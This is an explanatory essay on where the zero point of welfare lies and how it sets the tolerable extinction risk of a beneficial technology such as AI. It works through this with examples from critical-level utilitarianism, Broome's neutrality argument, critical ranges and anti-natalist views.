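# The zero point of welfare and how it decides trade-offs between benefit and catastrophe

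## What a zero point is and which choices depend on it

A welfare scale gives numbers to how well people's lives go. Its zero point is the level that has the same value as being dead or not existing. Health economists need a zero point when they compare a treatment that saves a few lives with one that relieves pain in many, and philosophers need one when they ask whether a larger population is better than a smaller one. The zero point also matters for decisions about technologies that could make everyone better off but might cause human extinction. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should press on with artificial intelligence, which may speed up growth and may also end humanity. Answering this requires giving extinction a value on the same scale as good and bad lives, and the answer depends largely on that value.

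### A gamble on everyone's survival

Suppose that everyone alive stands at 7 on a welfare scale from 0 to 10. A new technology would raise them all to 9 for the rest of their lives, but with some probability p it would kill them all instead. (The numbers are illustrative. Small calculations like this one are worked here; figures from published work carry the name of their source.)

Write u0 for the present level, u1 for the level if the technology works, and z for the point on the scale equal in value to being dead. The status quo is worth u0. The gamble is worth the average of its two outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so it is at least as good as the status quo when

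(1 − p) × u1 + p × z ≥ u0.

Collecting the terms in p gives u1 − u0 ≥ p × (u1 − z). The improved life is better than being dead, so u1 − z is positive and both sides can be divided by it:

p ≤ (u1 − u0) / (u1 − z).

The right-hand side is the tolerated risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the gamble is still at least as good as the status quo. The numerator is the welfare people stand to gain, and the denominator is the difference in welfare between the improved life and death. With the numbers above, the tolerated risk is 2 / (9 − z).

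| Point equal to being dead (z) | Calculation | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 9 | 22% |
| 2 | 2 / 7 | 29% |
| 5 | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| 7 | 2 / 2 | 100% |

The technology is the same in every row. At z = 7, people's present lives are worth no more to them than death, so they have nothing to lose and should take the gamble at any odds. At z = 8 the formula gives 200%, which is not a possible probability but means that certain extinction, worth 8, is better than the status quo, worth 7. Moving the zero from 0 to 2 adds about 6 percentage points to the tolerated risk, while moving it from 5 to 7 adds 50. For this gamble, a dispute about the zero point therefore matters much less at the bottom of the scale than a dispute of the same size near the level at which people now live.

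Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, consider where to put the zero point on a 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction. The midpoint, 5, looks natural because a person there is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but it implies that extending the lives of people who report less than 5, a substantial number worldwide, would be bad. If the zero point is at the bottom of the scale, no life can count as bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can answer below 0. A number in between softens both problems, though Dupret and Plant think any particular choice there lacks a theoretical justification.

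The derivation makes two assumptions. The first is that options are ranked by expected total welfare, which Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) describe in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* as a core framework for evaluating policies when both risk and population size vary. Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome would tolerate less risk in the first three rows. The second is that, if everyone survives, the technology changes neither the number of people nor the length of their lives. The number of people and the number of years then multiply every term in the inequality and cancel, so neither appears in the formula.

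Economists had this kind of model before they applied it to AI. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, calls it a "Russian roulette" model. A single agent is born in each period and decides whether to do research. With probability 1 − π the research raises consumption from c to c1, and with probability π it kills the agent. Jones sets the utility of death at zero, so the agent does research when (1 − π) × u(c1) is greater than u(c). Equivalently, the agent does research when π is below (u(c1) − u(c)) / u(c1), which is the tolerated risk with z at 0. Jones adds that we are free to give death any value. This seems to contradict the table, where the result depends entirely on the value of death.

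### What kind of scale welfare needs

The contradiction disappears once we identify which changes to a scale merely relabel it. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classifies scales by the transformations that leave them intact, and three of his types matter here.

An ordinal scale records only order. The standard example is the hardness scale for minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the size of the gaps between numbers carries no information. Any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed, which makes an ordinal scale useless for evaluating gambles. For example, squaring the three numbers in the first row of the table changes 0, 7 and 9 to 0, 49 and 81. This keeps the order but raises the tolerated risk from 2/9, or 22%, to 32/81, or 40%.

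An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, also records the relative size of differences. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 15, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. In *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Rabinowicz (2009) gives a parallel example for welfare, with four lives at 10, 6, 5 and 3. The gap between the first two lives is twice the gap between the last two, but it does not follow that the life at 10 is twice as good as the life at 5, because the zero is arbitrary.

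A ratio scale has a zero that is not arbitrary, so only its unit is open to choice. Mass, length and temperature measured from absolute zero are examples. By Stevens's test, a scale is not a ratio scale if one can add a constant to every value and the scale still serves its purpose.

We can apply the test to the gamble, starting from the first row, where the status quo is 7, success is 9 and death is 0. Adding 10 to everything, including death, gives 17, 19 and 10, and the tolerated risk is (19 − 17) / (19 − 10), still 2/9. This is the freedom Jones has in mind. Adding 10 to the lives only, with death still at 0, lowers the tolerated risk to 2/19, or about 11%. Subtracting 5 from the lives only, which is equivalent to moving death up by 5, raises it to 2/4, the 50% in the table's third row.

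So setting death at zero decides nothing until an economist also assigns a number to an ordinary life. Jones states that once death is set at zero, the utility of living has to be above zero, or people would prefer death. Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, explain why economists can usually ignore the matter. Most applied economics depends only on marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more consumption, which doesn't change when a constant is added to utility. Questions of life and death also depend on the level of utility.

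The tolerated risk is one difference in welfare divided by another, so an interval scale is enough to calculate it, provided death has a place on the scale. Welfare does not need an absolute zero like that of mass. Similarly, working out how far a lake is from freezing requires knowing the freezing point, whatever number the scale gives it, but not absolute zero.

Philosophers who speak of the total welfare in a population need more than a chosen zero point. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, points out that if two systems are each at 2 degrees Celsius, their temperatures do not in any sense sum to 4. Calling the freezing point "zero" does not change this, and Nebel argues that calling some level of welfare zero does not make sums of welfare meaningful either. One would have to show that lives at that level contain no welfare. Nebel lists several candidates for such a level, including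 the value of never existing, the value of a life that never gets better or worse, and the value that lives approach as they become arbitrarily short. Each rests on contentious assumptions, and it is not obvious that they pick out the same level. Nebel leaves open that a chosen zero may serve other purposes, and evaluating a gamble seems to be one of them.

### Which choices need the zero

If a policy would move three people from welfare levels of 8, 6 and 4 to 7, 7 and 5, it would raise their total from 18 to 19. If the zero point is moved up to 5, their scores become 3, 1 and −1 before the policy and 2, 2 and 0 after it. The totals are then 3 and 4, so the policy is still better by 1. Raising the zero point subtracts the same amount from each person's score in both outcomes, so the difference between the totals doesn't change as long as both outcomes have the same number of people. Most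 ordinary policy questions, such as those about taxes, schools or noise, meet this condition and don't need a zero point.

Risk alone does not make a choice depend on the zero point either. Suppose the technology in the opening gamble could not kill anyone but might leave everyone at 3. The tolerated risk would be 2 / (9 − 3), or 33%. Adding a constant to every welfare level would not change this figure, because people would still be alive in the bad outcome and their level would shift by the same amount.

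If a fourth person is born with welfare 4, the total for the original three rises from 18 to 22 when measured from 0, but falls from 3 to 2 when measured from 5. The direction changes because the 5 is subtracted once per person, so three times before the birth and four times after it. Ranking populations by average welfare avoids this problem, since the average falls from 6 to 5.5 when measured from 0 and by the same amount from any other zero. But this method can't rank extinction, because an empty population has no average.

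The zero point affects comparisons between lives of different lengths just as it affects comparisons between populations of different sizes. Suppose one life lasts 50 years at welfare level 7 and another lasts 40 years at level 8. The longer life has more total welfare if the zero is at 0 (350 against 320), but less if the zero is at 5 (100 against 120), and the two are equal if the zero is at 3. Hall and Jones's basic model has the same structure, since it multiplies life expectancy by yearly utility to get a person's expected lifetime utility. Adding a constant to yearly utility makes an extra year more valuable relative to extra consumption, a point they credit to the economist Sherwin Rosen, who made it in 1988.

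The choice of zero point can have a large effect on real priorities. Dupret and Plant work in WELLBYs, or wellbeing-adjusted life years, each of which is one point on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Someone whose life is saved and who then lives 30 more years at 7 gains 60 WELLBYs if the zero point is at 5 and 150 if it is at 2. Moving the zero point from 5 to 2 therefore makes a charity that prevents such deaths two and a half times as effective by this measure, even though the facts about the people it saves are the same. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* also says that researchers need a zero point only when they trade quantity of life against quality. To compare how much different programmes improve lives, they need only people's answers to be comparable with one another and evenly spaced.

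Some choices that seem to concern only the length of existing lives also change how many people ever live. In the long run, this is the main effect of safer roads, because many of the people saved will have children, and those children will have children. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, observes that economists who value road safety routinely leave these descendants out. Whether that is right depends on a further question about zero, which people often miss when they use the word "worth".

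### Worth continuing, worth having lived, worth adding

"A life worth living" can mean that the life is worth continuing, that the whole life is worth having lived, or that the world is better for containing it. The zero point can fall at a different level of welfare for each meaning.

The question about continuing a life is the easiest to understand. *A Life Worth Living* (2004), a chapter of John Broome's book *Weighing Lives*, defines the boundary as the level of welfare at which extending a life is exactly as good for the person as not extending it. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, describes a woman who loses her legs in a car accident and still thinks she is lucky to be alive. She compares her whole life, including the hard years, with the life that would have ended at the crash. She could have had either life, so the comparison is an ordinary one.

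The comparison is harder for a whole life, because there is no earlier part to compare it with. One response is to compare the life with never existing. Brown thinks such comparisons are meaningless, since a person who never exists has no level of welfare, while Rabinowicz sees no special difficulty in them. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) avoid this dispute in *The structure of critical sets* by calling a life neutral if it is as good, for the person living it, as a life without any experiences. They follow the usual convention of setting that level at zero.

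A life can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If the zero is at 2, someone who lives for 40 years at 1 and then for 20 years at 3 has a life worth continuing from the age of 40, because every later year is above the zero. Measured from the zero, though, the years add up to 40 × (−1) + 20 × 1 = −20, so the life was not worth having lived. Seventy years at 8 followed by a last year at 0 make a life that was worth having lived but was not worth continuing into that last year. This arithmetic assumes that a life is worth the sum of its years, which is open to doubt. Cullity (2005), in *Weighing Lives*, a review of Broome's book, offers Nelson Mandela as a counterexample. Mandela's years in prison were bad, but his triumph over them made his life as a whole better.

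David Benatar's anti-natalism, the view that it is better never to have been, is an extreme case of the gap between starting and continuing a life. Benatar resists the conclusion that people now alive would be better off dead, because death deprives them of the good things in life and annihilates them. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) examines both reasons and describes the question as unresolved. If Benatar is right, the fact that people are glad to go on living is little evidence about whether it is good to create more of them.

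Whether a life is worth adding depends on whether it makes the world better, and a life that is good for the person need not do so. *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004), another chapter of Broome's book, argues that there is a single level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Many writers call this the critical level, and Bossert and colleagues stress that it can differ from the level of a neutral life. If the zero for the person is 2 and the critical level is 4, someone who lives steadily at 3 has a life that is good for them and worth continuing, but the world would have been better without it. Broome's theory allows for this, but Rabinowicz finds it rather implausible that a life that is good for the person living it should make the world worse.

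An extinction gamble involves both continuing lives and adding them, because extinction would cut short the lives of people now alive and prevent all later lives. Suppose a life is worth continuing above 2 and worth adding above 5. If only people now alive count, the tolerated risk in the opening example is 29%. If future people also count, vastly outnumber the living, and would also be raised from 7 to 9, the tolerated risk approaches 50%. With these numbers, concern for future generations makes the gamble look better, contrary to what many people would expect, because each future life has less value above its threshold than a present life has.

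### Where the numbers come from

Researchers have tried to place the zero in several ways, which do not all address the same question. Philosophers mostly argue about which lives are worth adding. Economists infer the value of staying alive from what people pay to reduce small risks of death, and health researchers infer it from the years of life that patients or members of the public say they would give up to escape illness. Both methods measure how people who already exist value continuing to live. Some modellers set the zero by mathematical convention. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models growth and extinction risk from AI, assumes that consumption never falls below one unit. Under the standard utility function it uses, this keeps utility from going negative. The assumption is mathematically convenient, but it isn't evidence about how good anyone's life is.

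People's answers to survey questions about where the zero point lies depend heavily on the wording. The estimates that Dupret and Plant collect range from 0.56 to 6.05 on a 0 to 10 scale. In the opening gamble, a zero point of 0.56 would mean tolerating a 24% risk of extinction, and a zero point of 6.05 would mean tolerating a 68% risk.

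## Philosophical arguments about which lives are worth adding

Extinction would prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later, and they may vastly outnumber the people alive today. How good or bad their absence would be depends on the critical level, the quality of life above which adding a person makes the world better. Nobody can observe this level, because it concerns the value of a world rather than anyone's satisfaction with their own life. Philosophers propose a rule for ranking populations, work out what it implies for small invented cases, and ask whether they can believe the results. In the cases below, each number is the welfare in one person's whole life, and zero is a life that is neutral for the person living it.

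### What makes a life neutral

Setting zero at a neutral life leaves open which lives are neutral. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley lists three standards philosophers have used. The first is non-existence, so that a life is neutral if it is exactly as good for the person as never existing. The second is a life spent constantly at a level of welfare that is neither good nor bad to live through. The third is a life with nothing good or bad in it, which Thornley calls a blank life and illustrates with a minute of dreamless sleep. Bossert and colleagues use a similar standard, a life without experiences.

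People also describe a neutral life as one in which the good balances the bad. This adds nothing new if goods and bads have a precise rate of exchange, because a life with 50 units of happiness and 50 of suffering then equals a blank life. Thornley doubts that they have one. A turbulent life of extreme highs and lows can seem neither better nor worse than a drab life of Muzak and potatoes. If the two were exactly equal, the slightest improvement to the drab life would make it the better one, but adding ketchup to the potatoes doesn't seem to do that. Two lives are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. If a turbulent life can be incommensurable with a blank one, "neither good nor bad" covers many very different lives, and zero is more like a blurred region than a point.

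Using non-existence as the standard requires comparing it with a life. Brown thinks this comparison is meaningless, and Rabinowicz disagrees. Some philosophers who reject the comparison still say that a good life benefits the person who gets it. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, attributes this position to Jeff McMahan, who thinks existence can be good for a person but not better for them than never existing. Roberts thinks it can be both, and does not find McMahan's reasons for accepting only the first claim credible.

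A blank life avoids the difficulty because somebody lives it. Either a blank life or non-existence can serve as the standard for most purposes, but Thornley notes an exception. Some theories hold that every life can be ranked against every other, but that a whole range of lives cannot be ranked against the standard. On those theories the standard cannot be a life, so it must be non-existence.

### The total view

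The simplest rule is the total view, also called total utilitarianism, which sets the critical level at the neutral level. One population is at least as good as another if the sum of its members' welfare is at least as great. Three people who each have a welfare level of 2, for a total of 6, are therefore better than one person at 5.

The total view gives a simple account of why extinction would be bad. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) explains that, on this view, each extra good life improves the world by the same amount however many people there are already, so if our descendants would be numerous and reasonably happy, most of the loss would consist of lives that never begin. The conclusion depends on how many descendants we would have and how happy they would be. It also depends on the welfare of animals, which the total view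 counts too, because humanity displaces wild animals and farms others in great numbers.

One of the strongest arguments for the total view starts with ten people at welfare level 10. The first step raises each of them to 11 and adds 100 people at 1. The original ten are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so it is hard to see how the world has become worse. The second step brings everyone to 2. This raises the total from 210 to 220 and removes the inequality, which also looks like an improvement. If both steps are improvements, 110 people at 2 are better than ten people at 10. The argument is a variant of the mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Its second step uses a principle that Mogensen calls non-anti-egalitarianism, which says that among the same people, a perfectly equal distribution with a higher total is better.

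The total view implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that any population of wonderful lives is worse than some larger population of lives barely worth living. For example, ten people at welfare level 9 have a total of 90, so the total view ranks 91 people at level 1 as better. Many people take this as an argument against the view.

Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, among others, accept the conclusion. Another reply keeps the total but changes what is summed. On the version Mogensen calls lexical total utilitarianism, each life has two scores, one for higher goods and one for lower pleasures. Each score is summed separately across lives, and the lower total is used only to break ties in the higher. Ten lives at (100, 0) are then better than any number at (0, 1). This implies a sharp break somewhere between them, since a life with the smallest trace of a higher good also outranks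 any number of lives without one. Mogensen applies the view to extinction and concludes that the best human lives, if they contain higher goods, could outweigh any number of lives that are only slightly bad, perhaps including those of the nearly 9 billion broiler chickens that American farms produced in 2007.

### Raising the critical level

In 1984 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a different way out, critical-level utilitarianism, which they later developed with Walter Bossert. One chooses a critical level q, subtracts it from each person's welfare and then adds up the results:

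value of a population = (w1 − q) + (w2 − q) + (w3 − q) + …

Here w1, w2 and so on are the welfare levels of its members. When q is 0, this is the total view. When q is 4, one person at welfare 5 contributes 1, while three people at welfare 2 contribute −2 each, or −6 in total, which reverses the ranking in the earlier example.

The main reason for choosing a positive critical level q is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen mentions another reason, that a positive q favours long lives over short ones. One life at 10 and two shorter lives at 5 each have the same total welfare, but if q is 2, the long life contributes 8 and the two short ones contribute 6 together.

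The drawback of raising q is that lives between zero and q make the world worse, even though they are good for the people who live them. Adding enough of these lives can be worse than adding a life of misery, which is known as the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose q is 2 and the choice is between adding one person at −10 and adding 13 people at 1. The miserable life contributes −10 − 2 = −12 and the 13 good lives contribute 13 × (1 − 2) = −13, so it is better to add the miserable one. The table repeats this calculation for other critical levels and gives the number of modest lives needed to outweigh ten people at 9.

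| Critical level (q) | Lives one point above q that outweigh ten lives at 9 | Good lives at 1 that are worse to add than one life at −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 lives at 1 | no number |
| 2 | 71 lives at 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 61 lives at 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 41 lives at 6 | 4 |

As q rises, the lives that outweigh the wonderful ones become better, so the Repugnant Conclusion becomes easier to accept. But it also takes fewer good lives to do more harm than one terrible life. The rule does rank adding nobody above adding either the good lives or the terrible one, but that defence doesn't help when somebody will be born whatever we do. Bykvist (2007) finds the same dilemma in the theory that John Broome offers as a default, which subtracts a critical level from the sum of momentary wellbeing in each life. Bykvist notes that Broome admits the problem.

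Thornley argues that the problem remains whatever the value of q. Suppose that q, the critical level, is 2, and that two lives at 2.01 and 1.99 differ only in that the second has a gumdrop's worth less pleasure and a hangnail's worth more pain. Ten lives at 9 are worth 70, so 7,001 lives at 2.01 are better. Ten lives at −9 are worth −110, so 11,001 lives at 1.99 are worse. A gumdrop and a hangnail therefore separate lives that, in sufficient numbers, are better than any paradise from lives that, in sufficient numbers, are worse than any hell. The claim about paradise is hard to believe if q is low, and the claim about hell is hard to believe if q is high. One life at 2.01 is also better than any number at 1.99, which seems especially odd if the lives are long and turbulent, since a hangnail is then a tiny part of them.

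Short lives cause a separate problem, because few of them can reach a critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen infers that adding most animals would make the world worse even if their lives were good for them. The same would be true of adding the copies of human minds, each lasting minutes or hours, that the economist Robin Hanson expects to do most of the work in a future economy of brain emulations. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson suggest a lower critical level for species whose members have less integrated lives. But if the level for ants were zero, a large enough number of ants with barely good lives would be better than any human population, which brings back the Repugnant Conclusion.

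Critical-level utilitarians therefore consider the loss of future generations bad only if their lives would on average have been above the critical level, q. In the opening gamble, people now live at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, so a critical level of 8 would make the absence of future people better than the status quo. Some numerical models of extinction risk also include a critical level, and its value is equally open to dispute.

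### Broome and the intuition of neutrality

Many people would reject the whole exercise of asking which lives are worth adding, because they think it good to help people who exist or will exist but see no value either way in there being more people. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this view is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Broome calls it the intuition of neutrality. The intuition is about the value of the new life itself. The newcomer's use of resources that others need, an explanation Broome considers, can't be its source, because people who are already alive use up resources too, and nobody concludes that we should be glad to be rid of them. The intuition covers a wide range of welfare levels but not all of them, since almost everyone agrees that adding a life of suffering is bad.

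Broome finds the intuition attractive but argues that it is false. Mogensen sets out the argument using two people: Afryea, who exists in any case, and Beom-seok, who may or may not exist.

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

If "neutral" means "equally good", then B and C are each exactly as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. But C is better than B, since it is better for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea. So on this reading there can be at most one neutral level, although Broome allows that it may vary with the size and welfare of the existing population.

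The natural way to avoid this problem is to say that worlds with different populations are incommensurable, so A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good. Then nothing follows about how B compares with C. Broome replies with worlds like D and E. Adding Beom-seok at 1 is neutral, so D is not worse than A. E is better than D, because the same two people exist and E has a higher total shared equally. So E is not worse than A. But moving from A to E makes Afryea worse off and adds a life that is supposed to be neutral, so the neutral addition has cancelled the harm. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it cancels bad things and, by a similar argument, good ones.

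In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome cites an estimate that in a pessimistic scenario climate change will cause 73 deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, or around 7 million that year. Climate change will also alter how many people are ever born, probably by a large number, because a few extra people now mean extra people in every later generation. If those changes are greedily neutral, they will probably cancel the badness of the killing, and climate change will be neither good nor bad. Broome thinks this is absurd and concludes that there is a single critical level, which means that adding a person is almost always either good or bad.

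The argument for a single neutral level does not establish where that level is, so it does not show that extinction would be bad. Most people feel that it would be, and Broome points out that this feeling already conflicts with the intuition of neutrality, since extinction is an extreme reduction in population. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) quotes Broome's book *Climate Matters*, which says that the absence of future people must be expected to be good or bad, that it seems most plausible that it is bad, and that philosophers have a lot of work to do before they can be sure. This is a problem for models of extinction risk, because the value of future lives is probably the largest term in the calculation and Broome is not certain whether it is positive or negative.

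Part of the intuition may still hold as a claim about what we ought to do. A couple who could have a happy child may do nothing wrong by not having one, even if the child would make the world better. Broome suggests that we may similarly have no moral responsibility for the size of the population. That would change what we ought to do about extinction, but not how bad it is.

Several philosophers reject the principle in Broome's argument that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must make a bad thing. Mogensen lists Rabinowicz, Frick and Nebel among those who think it reasonable to give up this principle. Frick interprets neutrality as parity, a fourth relation between two things besides better, worse and equally good. Frick argues that if worlds with and without an extra person are on a par, there is no reason to expect neutral additions to behave like adding zero to a sum.

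Greediness also affects an argument that neutrality makes extinction desirable. The procreation asymmetry combines neutrality about adding happy lives with the belief that adding miserable lives makes the world worse. Some of the billions of future people will be miserable, and on this view the happiness of the rest adds no value, so it seems best to have no more people. Mogensen answers with a case in which Afryea has a welfare level of 5 and two other people may be added. Adding both at 1 is neutral. Adding them at −1 and 5 is better than adding both at 1, since one gains 4 and the other loses 2. So adding a miserable life together with a happy one need not be worse than adding nobody. A supporter of the asymmetry who accepts greedy neutrality can therefore resist the conclusion that extinction would be better.

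Such a supporter will find it harder to show that extinction would be worse. Frick proposes that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response is to try to sustain it, whatever the number of happy lives. Frick takes no stand on how weighty this reason is, so the proposal gives no number to weigh against the benefits of a risky technology. Mogensen adds that if greediness lets extra lives swallow up bad things, the many lives in a long human future might also swallow up the value of humanity's survival, leaving that future no better than extinction.

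### Critical ranges

A formal theory can build in the intuition of neutrality by replacing the single critical level with a range. One population is then at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every level q in the range. Thornley's example compares one person at 5 with three people at 2, with a range from 0 to 4. At q = 0 the totals are 5 and 6, so the three people rank higher. At q = 4 the totals are 1 and −6, so the one person ranks higher. Neither population is better, because the ranking changes within the range.

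Philosophers interpret this disagreement in different ways. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson treat it as incomparability. Mozaffar Qizilbash and Rabinowicz treat it as parity, which for Rabinowicz means that it is permissible to prefer either option. Broome argues for a single level and uses a range to represent vagueness about where it lies, like the vagueness about how many hairs separate bald people from others.

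With a critical range, the opening gamble is incomparable with the status quo at some levels of risk. Suppose the range runs from 2 to 5 on the 0 to 10 scale, and that future people are so numerous that only they matter to the total. The tolerated risk is then 29% at q = 2 and 50% at q = 5, as before. The gamble is at least as good as the status quo if the risk of extinction is 29% or less, worse if it is above 50%, and incomparable in between. If the range runs from 2 to 8, it includes the level at which people now live, and no risk is high enough to make the gamble worse than the status quo. If the range is wide enough, the loss of future people therefore doesn't count against any gamble of this kind.

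Bossert and colleagues show that philosophers have treated two definitions as the same, although they differ at the exact ends of a range. Under critical-band utilitarianism, the older theory, a population is at least as good as another of a different size if it is at least as good for every level in the range. Under critical-range utilitarianism, it is better only if it is strictly better for every level. If the range runs from 2 to 4 and includes both ends, adding a person at exactly 4 is an improvement for levels below 4 and makes no difference at 4 itself. The new population is therefore better under the critical-band theory, but the two populations are incomparable under the critical-range theory. The theories coincide only if the range excludes both its ends. The result clears up a confusion that goes back to work Bossert published with Blackorby and Donaldson in 1996, but it should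 make little difference to estimates of tolerated risk because it affects only lives exactly on a boundary.

Thornley's objections are more damaging, and the main one sharpens Broome's complaint about greed. Suppose the range is 0 to 4, one person's welfare falls from 20 to 19, and someone is added at 2. At q = 4 the value falls from 16 to 13, but at q = 0 it rises from 20 to 21, so the change is not for the worse. Even if the first person falls to −20, adding 21 people at 2 is enough to give the same result, because the total at q = 0 is then −20 + 42 = 22. Thornley argues that wherever the range lies, either lives with nothing bad in them or lives with nothing good in them will be able to offset losses in this way. On some versions of the view, a wonderful population together with enough blank lives would be no better than an awful population.

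Critical ranges also treat similar lives in oddly different ways. If a life containing one second of happiness falls inside the range and a life containing two seconds lies above it, then no number of the one-second lives can be better than a single two-second life, even though together they might contain centuries more happiness. A range also makes no difference when comparing populations of equal size. The theory subtracts the same multiple of q from both totals, which cancels out, so it ranks every such pair, including the single turbulent life and the single drab one.

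Thornley's own proposal, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, locates the imprecision within lives. It holds that there is often no exact exchange rate between different goods and bads, so some lives and populations are incommensurable. For example, a child who must eat a hundred peas to get some jelly may find the trade neither worth making nor worth refusing, and removing one pea need not change this. The view implies that a life with only good in it is always worth adding, and Thornley argues that it avoids every form of the Sadistic Conclusion and the worst cases of greed. But almost all lives mix good and bad, and the view gives no sharp zero for them. Anyone who accepted it would have to expect a range of tolerated risks rather than a single figure.

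### Views on which no life rises above zero

On the theories so far, some lives are good enough to be worth adding, or at least good for the people who have them. A smaller group of philosophers denies that any life can score above zero. In a 1998 essay, Christoph Fehige defended antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference has no positive value and a frustrated one is bad. Someone with 100 preferences, 99 of them satisfied, scores −1 on this view, but would score 98 if we subtracted frustrations from satisfactions. Fehige concludes that "nothing can be better than an empty world".

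It seems incredible that one small frustration could turn a wonderful life into one that should not begin. Knutsson (2024), who shares Fehige's general outlook, quotes Fehige's reply, which compares such a life to a full barrel from which one glass of water has been taken. The barrel is only slightly less full than it could be, and the life falls only slightly short of the best possible score, which is zero. The comparison shows that the view needn't treat a nearly perfect life as terrible, but it does not establish the disputed claim that a full barrel is no better than no barrel.

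David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Compared with never existing, a life's pains are therefore a disadvantage, but its pleasures are not an advantage. Since every actual life contains some pain, he concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

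Mogensen thinks Benatar's argument fails even if the asymmetry is true, because it depends on the same principle as Broome's, that a bad thing plus a neutral thing makes a bad thing. On Benatar's view, a life with two periods, each containing one unit of mild pleasure and no pain, is neither a harm nor a benefit compared with never existing. A life with five units of happiness in the first period and one unit of suffering in the second seems better for the person than the mild life, so it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever better for someone to accept pain at one time for greater happiness at another.

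In Knutsson's view there is no positive welfare, and what people call pleasure may be only the absence of distress, an idea that goes back to Epicurus and to nineteenth-century German philosophers. On this view, the best possible population is zero. Knutsson gives most credit to Clark Wolf, whose theory ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other considerations only to break ties.

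The best argument for these views is that if happiness in some lives can make up for misery in others, enough slightly happy lives can make up for a great deal of misery. On the total view, ten people at 9, with a total of 90, are worse than five people at −9 together with 136 people at 1, whose total is −45 + 136 = 91. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A critical level of 2 avoids this result in that example, but a similar one brings it back. Ten people at 9 are then worth 70, while five at −9 and 126 at 3 are worth −55 + 126 = 71. Knutsson holds that no quantity of happiness for some people justifies hellish lives for others, and thinks theories that allow this exchange have a more serious problem than those that don't.

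The main objection is that these views make extinction desirable. R. N. Smart raised it in 1958 against negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering. A weapon that killed everyone painlessly would prevent all later human suffering, so the theory would favour using it. Mogensen points out that animals would go on suffering after humans had gone, so the theory implies that it would be best for all beings capable of welfare to die out, not humans alone. Frick has said that most people find anti-natalism implausible and that it counts seriously against any theory that leads to it. Knutsson does not think the extinction implication counts against the view, and he replies to Frick that what most people find implausible is close to no argument at all.

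Neither side can settle this by appealing to intuitions the other does not share. The claim that pleasure is only relief is easier to assess, and it is hard to believe. Someone who hears a beautiful song through an open window may have had no craving or boredom for it to relieve. If even one such experience is good in itself, some possible life has welfare above zero, though this does not settle whether its happiness could outweigh someone else's misery.

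If every life has a value below zero, a gamble on a risky technology gets better as the probability of extinction rises. Suppose people now stand at −3, success would raise them to −1, and extinction is worth 0. With a probability p of extinction, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × (−1), which is better than −3 for any p. The technology's benefits hardly matter, since certain extinction would be better than success. A common utility function in economics also gives every life a negative value, but this is a result of the algebra and does not express anyone's view of life. In Fehige's theory, the absence of descendants is not bad, but a violent extinction is still bad for the living because it frustrates their desire to live.

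### What is lost when people never exist

McMahan and Roberts have recently argued about whether that absence is a loss. In *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (2024), McMahan tries to explain the intuition that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. He starts from Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone who takes it better off but infertile. Roberts adds illustrative numbers. If everyone takes the pill, existing people have a welfare level of 10 and nobody comes after them. If many refuse, existing people are at 8 and a great many later people live at 10. McMahan thinks taking the pill makes the world worse, although it is better for everybody who exists. He concludes that the reason must lie with the people who would have had good lives, and that they matter for their own sakes.

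Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter and that a good life would benefit them, but thinks the argument is missing a premise, that a loss counts against a world even if the person who suffers it never exists there. Roberts instead proposes the loss distinction thesis, under which a person's loss counts against a world only if that person does or will exist there. In one of Roberts's examples, mistreating the kitten in your hands makes the world worse, but failing to create another kitten does not seem to make it worse in nearly the same way, and creating twenty happy kittens would not make up for the mistreatment.

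McMahan has two main arguments against a position of this kind. The first is that happy and miserable possible people should be treated alike, so if the prospect of misery is a reason not to create someone, the prospect of happiness should be a reason to create them. Roberts's thesis explains why the two cases differ without denying that either person matters. The miserable person exists in the world where they lose out, so their loss counts against that world. The happy person loses out only in a world that doesn't contain them, so their loss doesn't count against it.

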